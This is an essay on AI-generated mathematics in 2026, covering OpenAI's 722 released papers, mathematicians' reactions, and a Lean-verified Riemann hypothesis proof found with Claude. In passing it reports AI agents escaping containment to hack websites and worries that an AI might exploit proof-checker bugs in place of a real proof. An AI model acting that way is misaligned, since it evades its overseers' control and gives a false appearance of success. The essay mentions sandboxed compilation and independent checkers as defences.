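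The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros whose real parts get arbitrarily close to 1 as you go further up the strip. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because under it no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number *θ* less than 1.

This limits how irregular the primes can be. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x* and Li(*x*) the standard estimate of that number. Then

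$$
|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\,x^{\theta}\log x
$$

for some constant *C*. There are more than 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, an illustrative *θ* of 0.9 would keep the error below 10⁹⁰, and the Riemann hypothesis, which makes *θ* equal to 1/2, brings it down to 10⁵⁰.

After Claude's August theorem, nearly a third of the zeros could still be almost anywhere in the strip. The October theorem limits how far any of them can be from the critical line. Six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded that result, though the October method may still be worth learning. Anyone who had started studying the October theorem on 7 October would have had to decide in November whether to continue.

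### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about systems of equations of the form

$$
x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p,
$$

where "mod *p*" means that only remainders after division by *p* matter. Take *p* = 7 and the equations *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 2, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 4 and *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 6. If you set *x*₁ = 0, the first equation forces *x*₂ = 5, the second forces *x*₃ = 1, and the third holds. When some assignment satisfies every equation, this method always finds one, because each value determines the next one uniquely.

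Now suppose that the best assignment satisfies only 99 per cent of the equations, and you don't know which ones are bad. A chain of 100 equations will contain one bad equation on average, and every value after it may be wrong. According to the conjecture, if *p* is large enough, even finding an assignment that satisfies 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

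The conjecture matters because it implies that many approximation methods are already as good as they can be. Max Cut, for example, is the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

### Aaronson's post of 7 October

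Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, works on quantum computing at the same university. The post that gave Benzon the word "mathocalypse" opens with their nine-year-old son taunting her by saying she "got cooked".

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls 6 October "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history" and picks out "treasures from Aladdin's cave". One paper shows that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from being able to flip coins. Another shows that a quantum computer can carry out any operation on *n* quantum bits efficiently if it can consult the right classical lookup table, though the paper gives no efficient way to build the table. This answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and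 most experts had expected the opposite answer.

He also lists a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*(log *n*)^0.999… steps, where the exponent has a long row of nines but is less than 1. This breaks the *n* log *n* barrier, which had stood since the 1960s. Ignoring constant factors, it would save far less than one step in a billion for numbers with a billion digits. That saving has no practical use, so any value the theorem has lies in the idea behind it.

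Aaronson was dismayed that hardly anyone understood the proofs. He quotes Moshkovitz's text messages from her first night with the Unique Games paper, which she found "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got past known impossibility results. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. Yet she felt vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture while many of her colleagues doubted it. She also wrote, eight weeks before Benzon's essay, that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens", which is close to his thesis.

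Benzon also quotes Aaronson's phrase "wonders and terrors", which comes from the title of Aaronson's earlier post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). That post is dated 15 September, three weeks before the 722 papers came out. Its terrors extend beyond mathematics. Aaronson describes AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, once a standard example of a warning sign, and says that such prophecies have come true. He was resigned rather than frightened about his own work. He doubts that he will ever again prove a theorem because somebody needs him to, in a passage that the economist Tabarrok (2026) quoted in a piece also titled *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*.

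On 8 November Aaronson (2026) reported that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. He was satisfied to have been right, awestruck, and disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. He was also worn out by the stream of solutions, "wondering when if ever we'll have time to digest it all". Benzon expects digestion to be slow, but Aaronson doubts it will happen at all, and the release of 722 papers at once gives him some reason to.

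### Reading and refereeing 722 papers

Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time on the Unique Games proof from its release until the end of October, with help from Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and Astra. On 4 November she gave a three-hour public lecture in Austin to nearly 200 people. She explained the new code at the centre of the proof but didn't get to the soundness analysis, which shows that no assignment can satisfy more than a small fraction of the constraints when the original instance has no solution.

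Several leading experts therefore needed more than three weeks to understand a result of the kind the model typically produced with three hours' worth of computing. At that rate, a single team would need about 25 years to work through all 372 groups. Different specialists can read different papers at the same time, and most results will be less demanding than this one, but the load is very uneven. Xiaolei Wu looked at the group theory section and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Henry Wilton counted at least thirteen problems on the list that he cares a lot about, and expected checking and digesting those proofs to take months.

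Journals normally spread this work out. An editor decides whether a paper is important enough to consider, then asks one or two experts to check it. OpenAI put the papers in a public GitHub repository instead of submitting them to journals, so no editor has ranked them and no referee has agreed to read any particular one. Wilton objected to this and to the absence of named authors, which also leaves a reader who gets stuck with no author to ask. He also complained that OpenAI had not shared its failure rate, though the figure of 4,000 attempts partly addresses this.

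Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code have been retracted. That is a tiny share, but it doesn't show how reliable the rest are, because it includes only the errors that people have found, and few people have read the collection closely.

Some readers had a head start. Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He was stunned, but he knew where to begin. Physical Superintelligence, the startup that obtained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof with an internal Claude model, told Aaronson about it several weeks before the announcement. By the time he wrote about it, experts had understood the proof, and four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford had written what he called "a beautiful-looking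 exposition".

That case counts against Benzon's claim that absorption has to be slow, because experts understood a major AI proof in weeks when it arrived alone and someone explained it. Much of the delay in October came from the way OpenAI published. The company seems to accept some of this, since it promised better explanations in future releases and money for workshops on understanding AI results.

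*Scott Aaronson reacts as OpenAI releases 722 maths papers* (Turner, 2026) reports that some mathematicians no longer end their papers with open conjectures, for fear that bots will collect them, and that others rush to publish before AI beats them to a result. If both habits spread, human papers will become less useful to readers just when there is much more to read.

### Grief, before and after the release

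The other post Benzon summarises is Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard, who had been very excited by the Jacobian counterexample in July. He sorts his colleagues' reactions by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He considers the first four "very well-represented" among mathematicians and gives examples of each.

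| Stage | Buzzard's example |
| --- | --- |
| Denial | the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work |
| Anger | essays by Vladimir Lazić and others |
| Bargaining | OpenAI's advisory group, which asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to fund human understanding of the results |
| Depression | a postdoc thinking of leaving research, and a doctoral student whose lemma ChatGPT proved at the first attempt |

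Buzzard published his post listing five stages of grief on 1 October, before the 722 papers appeared, so it describes reactions to the Navier-Stokes proof and other earlier results. Buzzard himself isn't grieving, and says he is "extremely excited" about the future of the field. He adds that he doesn't mean the list as criticism, and that some of the mathematicians it covers would probably insist that what they feel isn't grief.

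They would have a point, at least about "denial". The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, a prominent member of the Association, doesn't dispute that AI can prove hard theorems. He refuses to use it, and he objects to how little people learn from its results. His example is elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun explained the geometry behind the curve of rank 29 they found, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came as equations without an explanation. "We didn't *learn* anything really," Scholze said. This is a harder case for Benzon than a badly written proof, because there is no argument to absorb until somebody works one out.

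Buzzard argues that by hiding its results, OpenAI was forcing researchers to waste time on problems it had already solved, according to *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve?»* (Alonso, 2026). Five days later the company released them, which resolved that complaint but made mathematicians' grief worse. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, says he cried that night and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI drew on the advisory group's advice about how to publish but rejected its request to stop testing.

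### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Most of the people quoted so far have permanent jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, by three graduate students at MIT (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), collects the views of people who don't. It is based on 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries, almost all submitted before 6 October.

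About 70 per cent of respondents thought that, over the previous couple of months, they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) presents this as a loss of willingness, but the question was about the "probability of you continuing", as quoted in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). Someone who wants to stay but expects to find no job would also give a lower probability. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent think an academic post will be harder to get.

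DeepTech reports that among survey respondents who use AI in their research, more than half don't like using it and over 60 per cent pay for a subscription themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, mostly because they fear falling behind.

The sample isn't random. The questionnaire began as a way to gather material for a letter to one department and then spread, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to fill it in, so the true share among all young mathematicians may well be lower than 70 per cent. But the answers came before OpenAI's release, and the events of October and November seem unlikely to have reassured anyone.

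These figures matter for Benzon's argument because, if absorbing the results takes decades, today's graduate students will have to do most of that work. After the release, Henry Bradford wrote that learning to do mathematics well takes years of effort, and he worried that the incentives that led bright young people to make that effort may no longer exist.

### Two kinds of optimism

In October the mathematician Jonathan Kujawa, who also writes for 3 Quarks Daily, took an optimistic view in an essay called "Math is Gonna Be Alright". His title predicts that mathematics will be fine, while Benzon's calls the results a gift, and either could be true without the other. Mathematics could stay healthy because mathematicians ignored most of the machine's output and worked on whatever they enjoyed. Or the results could be a gift, to physicists and engineers for instance, while university departments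 shrank.

The two kinds of optimism are compatible if people can make a career of understanding AI results. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT proposed this in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), the day before the release. They expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to be first and to publish. They think AI won't make mathematicians obsolete, because people will still need to interpret what it produces, connect it with other work and repair the existing literature.

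Etingof and Gerovitch also see that hiring would have to change. They want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. Suppose a doctoral student spends a year working out why the Unique Games proof succeeds where earlier attempts failed. She would have no new theorem, so a committee that counts theorems would pass her over. Under their proposal, the committee would ask her to explain the proof at a blackboard.

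## November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis proved in 17 million lines of code

On 20 November, six weeks after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including Alpöge, could have explained at a blackboard. He had found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. Lean's community declared it correct the next day. In his essay, published eleven days later, Benzon states that no mathematician can read this proof.

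### Zeros, waves and primes

For any number *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

$$
\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.
$$

The product on the right has one factor for each prime *p*. Each factor is a sum, 1 + 1/*p*^*s* + 1/*p*^(2*s*) + …, and multiplying these sums gives the term 1/*n*^*s* exactly once for each positive whole number *n*, because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in just one way. The term 1/12^*s*, for example, is 1/4^*s* from the factor for 2 times 1/3^*s* from the factor for 3. The sum over all whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

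In 1859 Bernhard Riemann allowed *s* to be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum doesn't settle on a value when the real part is 1 or less, but the function can be extended smoothly in exactly one way to the rest of the complex plane, except at *s* = 1, where it is infinite. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find and hardly affect the count of primes. The non-trivial zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the first one above the real axis is near 1/2 + 14.13*i*. Riemann thought it "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) that every non-trivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. The introduction to Claude's August paper recounts that he didn't pursue a proof because his eight-page memoir didn't need one.

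Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the error in Li(*x*), an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. If the zero's real part is *β*, the height of the wave grows roughly like *x*^*β*. If every zero is on the line *β* = 1/2, the error never gets much beyond √*x*. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if any were off it, at least one would have *β* greater than 1/2, and the error would sometimes be far larger than √*x*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million and Li gives about 78,627, so the error is about 129, while √*x* is 1,000.

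Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which put a weight on each term of the zeta function's sum. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) uses division by 4 as an example. Numbers with remainder 1 get the weight +1, numbers with remainder 3 get −1, and even numbers get 0:

$$
L(s)=1-\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{5^s}-\frac1{7^s}+\cdots
$$

The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes split between the two remainders. Below a million, 39,175 primes have remainder 1 and 39,322 have remainder 3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that the non-trivial zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions lie on the same line, which keeps such splits nearly even for every divisor. Some mathematicians use the name for a similar claim about a wider family of functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover.

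### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) dates the work from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then supplied the decisive idea and a great deal of technical number theory that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

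Claude also helped draft a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Thomas Bloom, a number theorist at Manchester, said the length surprised him more than the claim. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments and plans to write the proof up properly and give talks. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and he rejects the cynical explanation of the timing.

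### Counting zeros several times over

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a similar problem. Take an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, but let *x* and *y* be remainders after division by a prime *p*. It usually has about *p* solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits the error to 2√*p*. Stepanov proved bounds of this kind with polynomials that are zero at every solution many times over. The polynomial (*x* − 5)³, for example, is zero at 5 with multiplicity 3, so it counts as having three zeros there. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros in this sense. If there are *N* solutions and the polynomial vanishes *m* times at each, then

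$$
mN\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}.
$$

The trick is to find a polynomial with a large *m* and a degree not much above *mp*.

You can test multiplicity by differentiating. For example, (*x* − 5)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 5. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which had kept Stepanov's method from being applied to the original hypothesis. Claude replaced differentiation with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift substitutes for some extra multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *x*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians.

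Bartosz Naskrecki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), traces what the chain is for. The basic quantity is

$$
G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac yn-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y,
$$

where Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the steady growth of the sum, so *G* measures how irregular the primes are. For *y* = 10 only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute. The sum is 9.11 and *G*(10) is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then apart from a negligible term, *G*(*y*) can't stray from log 2π, about 1.84, by more than 0.046√*y*. At 10 that allows a deviation of 0.15, and the actual one is 0.02.

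The theta lifts show that, for any small *ε*, a suitable combination of sums like *G* stays below *y*^(1/2+9*ε*) everywhere between some *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), where *Y* can be as large as you like. A zero to the right of the line would add a wave of height *y*^*β*, which can't cancel out because the combination uses only positive weights. There is no matching lower bound, but the proof doesn't need one, because the wave goes up about as often as it goes down and the upper bound is enough to exclude it. So there are no zeros to the right of the line, and by symmetry there are none to the left.

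The hypothesis follows from the bound by fairly standard analysis. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound, which also requires Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, two large areas of modern number theory.

### Buzzard's four questions

A reader who can't follow the argument has to rely on the Lean check. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on Xena that people should ask about any Lean proof written by AI. He had OpenAI's October papers in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's code. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

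The formal statement may not match the theorem people care about. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Longer statements are harder to judge. The company Axiom needed about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of the most intricate ones. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

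The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because a statement of it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described their work on it 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not have adjusted the wording to suit his proof. It fits into one short definition:

| Part of the Lean statement | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number *s* |
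| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at *s* |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, where the function is infinite |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is 1/2 |

Here it is useful that Lean counts 0 as a natural number, since *n* = 0 gives the first trivial zero, −2.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error on the day of the announcement, as he recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people had done the same by the next afternoon. Compiling a proof this long takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. One group compiled the Riemann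 proof in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in principle do anything, including deleting files. Volunteers also searched the code for `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, and found none.

Code this long could redefine the zeta function somewhere in its millions of lines and then prove something trivial that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis, using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found that they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

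Lean's kernel is software, so a false proof could pass by exploiting a bug in it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that an AI system might use one instead of proving the theorem. He hasn't seen one try this without instructions to do so. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In Sutherland's run, con-leche accepted the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted it, and a false proof could get through only if all of them had a bug.

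One check took longer than the others. The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reports that it was still working through that export the next morning. Buzzard was waiting for the full run of Comparator, the tool he had recommended for the third and fourth questions. Lean's own checker had by then accepted every file separately, so the delay gave little reason for doubt.

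The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself. The evidence for the result on Dirichlet L-functions comes from individuals such as Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he explains why all five of Alpöge's theorems have the intended meaning and reports that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran a second, independent kernel on the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems, and neither check found an error.

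Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A second proof of the generalized hypothesis, released the same day, was being checked this way. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and Brian Conrad, an expert, had been reading them for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned, and about eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they found with AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's proof appears to be flawed, but people can read it, unlike Alpöge's correct one.

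Mathematicians could use the theorem before anyone understood it. Until November, the Riemann hypothesis was in Lean as a statement with `sorry` for a proof, as a lecture called *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes, and people could still formalise results that assumed it. Those results no longer need the assumption. Volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalisation to get Robin's inequality, which holds for every whole number *n* above 5,040:

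$$
\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\log\log n,
$$

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*. For 10,080 the left side is 39,312 and the right side about 39,878. For 5,040 itself the inequality fails, with 19,344 against about 19,237. Nobody had to know how the Riemann proof works to obtain this, and by the definition of absorbing a proof nobody had absorbed anything.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

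On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted two rewritten versions of the proof in a repository called *grh-lean*. Benzon mentions the 300,000-line version, which Sernau calls the readable edition. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems as the original.

| Version | Lines | Compared with the original | Reading time at a minute per line, 40 hours a week |
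| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 1 | 136 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 1/57 | 2.4 years |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 1/224 | 7 months |

More than 99.5 per cent of the original code was therefore unnecessary for proving the theorems, and discovering this took five days. The shorter code is also easier to check. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition with six kernels, and Comparator accepted the proof after five hours.

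A minute per line is optimistic, though, and length is a poor guide to how hard a formal proof is to read. You can shorten a proof by merging nearly identical lemmas, which helps a reader, or by leaving more steps to automatic procedures, which doesn't. The one-word proof that two even numbers have an even sum was shorter than the version that explained it. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as his compact one, presumably because it spells out more.

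The original was hard even to survey, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, uses a classifier to predict which area of mathematics each file belongs to. The predictions match a language model's classifications only about half the time.

A reader would also need to know an unusual amount of mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Terence Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetry. Few people know all of that well, and a reader would need to know it even if the code were shorter.

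### What people could read by early December

Benzon's statement was accurate on 22 November, when Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end, but it needed some qualification by the time the essay appeared. Naskrecki's atlas had divided the argument into 14 components, with links to the code for each. Rubinstein had posted a 164-page guide to the case of the zeta function on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, in the style of classical number theory.

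Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that follow from published theorems. A specialist can read this part and see why the bound rules out zeros off the critical line. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but it proves none of them outright and works through only the simplest case in full. Rubinstein, who wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, calls it a work in progress. The Lean check doesn't cover its prose.

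On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, when Benzon's essay came out, Olga Holtz posted a paper called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). Her short derivation builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It needs a one-sided bound only on an average over the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), whereas the original used every point in a long interval. Holtz says she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound, so readers can follow the route from that bound to the Riemann hypothesis but still have to trust Lean for the bound itself.

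## The case for calling the results a gift

On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, Ngô Bảo Châu suggested what mathematicians should do with a proof whose hardest step they have to accept on Lean's authority. He wrote that proving a hard conjecture used to be a fair sign of deep understanding, but that machine proofs break that link. He thinks people should study what the machines produce as they study nature or data. Benzon builds on this suggestion, agreeing that the output is given to us to explore, and he calls it a gift in that sense.

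The argument has six steps:

1. A person who proved a hard conjecture had usually understood something new along the way.
2. An AI system can now prove one while no person understands anything new.
3. A proof is therefore no longer good evidence that somebody understands why the theorem is true.
4. The machine's proof may still contain ideas that people don't have.
5. People can find those ideas by studying the proof, as scientists study nature or data.
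6. Something valuable that you didn't work for and are free to explore is a gift.

Hardly anyone disputes that proofs have stopped being good evidence of understanding. The weaker claims are that the machines' proofs contain ideas people lack and that people will manage to extract them. Ngô is optimistic about both. In VietNamNet's *Science will not die even if AI surpasses human mathematicians* (2026), published a week later, he says exploring AI solutions in depth could expose mathematicians to new ideas, though he still finds it more satisfying to solve a hard problem alone. He adds that people, not machines, know what they want to understand.

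### Theorems as evidence

Ngô's own career shows how the old link worked. He won the Fields Medal in 2010 for proving the fundamental lemma, a statement that Robert Langlands needed for his programme. Langlands had expected a routine proof, but nobody found a general one for about three decades. Ngô proved the lemma using the Hitchin fibration, a geometric object that other mathematicians had studied for quite different reasons. Anyone who heard that he had proved it could infer that he had found something new.

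You can put the inference in terms of probability. Let *U* mean that an attempt on a problem produces new understanding, and *T* that it produces a proof. Bayes' rule gives the probability of understanding once you have seen a proof:

$$
P(U\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(T\mid U)\,P(U)+P(T\mid \text{not }U)\,P(\text{not }U)}.
$$

Take some invented numbers. One attempt in 100 leads to new understanding, and half of those attempts end in a proof. An attempt without new understanding succeeds only one time in 10,000. Then

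$$
P(U\mid T)=\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.5\times0.01+0.0001\times0.99}\approx0.98.
$$

If a machine succeeds half the time whether or not anyone understands anything, the 0.0001 becomes 0.5 and the answer drops to 0.01, the one in 100 you started with. The theorem is still true, but its proof is no longer evidence of anyone's understanding.

Bessis made the same point in April 2026, seven months before Ngô. He compares solving a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof. It showed that you had a new concept, much as typing the right password shows that you know it. His own reputation rests on his proof of the *K*(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. He thinks his better work was two definitions in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. One of them was the key to proving the conjecture. The profession rewarded the theorem, and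 Bessis says this was fair enough while concepts and theorems nearly always came together.

By September this view was common. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants good explanations to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs do. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes proofs as a proxy for understanding that loses its value when a machine can produce proofs without understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls results the residue of mathematical work and says that the profession had mistaken them for its product long before language models existed.

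András Juhász of Oxford comes close to suggesting, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that mathematicians console themselves for losing to AI by saying that problems are only proxies for building theories. While people were the best problem-solvers, the top journals and prizes mostly rewarded solving old problems. The idea that problems are only proxies started to circulate once AI had overtaken people at some of them. Juhász warns that AI may soon be good at building theories too. Bessis admits that the proxy idea sounds like a convenient excuse, but he can cite Thurston, who wrote in 2011 that the goal of mathematics is to develop better ways for people to see and think about the world.

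Bessis and Ngô disagree about the value of a proof that nobody understands. Bessis thinks it adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even if it is correct. His example is the 200,000 lines of Lean that the startup Math Inc produced with AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres as densely as possible in 8 and 24 dimensions. Other people can't easily build on this code, because a library needs general definitions and reusable lemmas that fit with the rest of the library. Alex Kontorovich calls getting a proof into that state "canonization" and says it is extremely difficult.

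Volunteers had spent years formalising the same theorems, but once Math Inc had taken the credit for being first, they had little to gain by tidying up its code. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalised mathematics, warned that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland". If he is right, a proof can leave the people who receive it worse off.

November's events partly answer this complaint. In April, Bessis rated AI's ability at canonization as barely above zero. Sernau, his colleagues and Claude then cut the Riemann proof to less than a fiftieth of its length in five days. A shorter proof doesn't necessarily have good definitions, but the tidying no longer depends entirely on unrewarded volunteers. Bessis had also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, although he didn't expect exactly that. The actual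 proof arrived in less than eight months and was more than eight times as long.

### "Nature", "data" and Platonism

Benzon dislikes Ngô's word "nature". Nature existed before anyone studied it, and saying the same of mathematics means accepting Platonism, the view that mathematical objects such as numbers and shapes exist independently of people, who discover facts about them. Benzon rejects Platonism, and he admits that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that the results are given to us to explore. If people make mathematics up, it is odd that they find unexplored territory in it.

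The tension seems milder than that. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, contrast the view that people invent mathematics, by introducing concepts and choosing axioms, with the view that they discover it. They add that the two sides needn't disagree about every part of mathematical practice. Both can accept, for example, that the consequences of a definition aren't up to us. People chose which numbers to call prime, but whoever first counted the primes below a million discovered that there are 78,498. Benzon and a Platonist would explain this differently, but they could still study the same proof.

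Similarly, during Benzon's training, he and Hays treated English sentences as material to analyse, even though people made the language. Ngô's other word, "data", suits this attitude better than "nature". It comes from the Latin for "things given", so it keeps the sense of a gift without implying that anything existed before people or machines produced it.

Benzon could borrow Bessis's position. Bessis calls himself a conceptualist and rejects both Platonism and formalism, the view that mathematics is a meaningless game with symbols. He thinks the symbols are meaningless in themselves, but people play the game because they project meaning onto it. With practice the objects come to feel real, which he attributes to changes in the brain, not to contact with another world.

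A conceptualist can say there is something to explore in Alpöge's code. But the code has no meaning until a reader supplies some, so the gift is smaller than it looks. Anthropic has provided symbols and a guarantee, and the recipients have to make the mathematics themselves.

### Where the ideas come from

AI systems also differ from nature in that they learned from mathematicians. Bessis calls all the connections that nobody has yet noticed in the existing literature "the Overhang", and he expects it to be gigantic. A professional mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, less than 0.1 per cent of the literature.

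One such connection began with John McKay's remark that

$$
196{,}883+1=196{,}884.
$$

The 196,883 comes from the study of the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, and the 196,884 from modular forms, which belong mainly to number theory. The two subjects had seemed unrelated, and a link between them sounded so absurd that people called it moonshine. Richard Borcherds received a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving the link.

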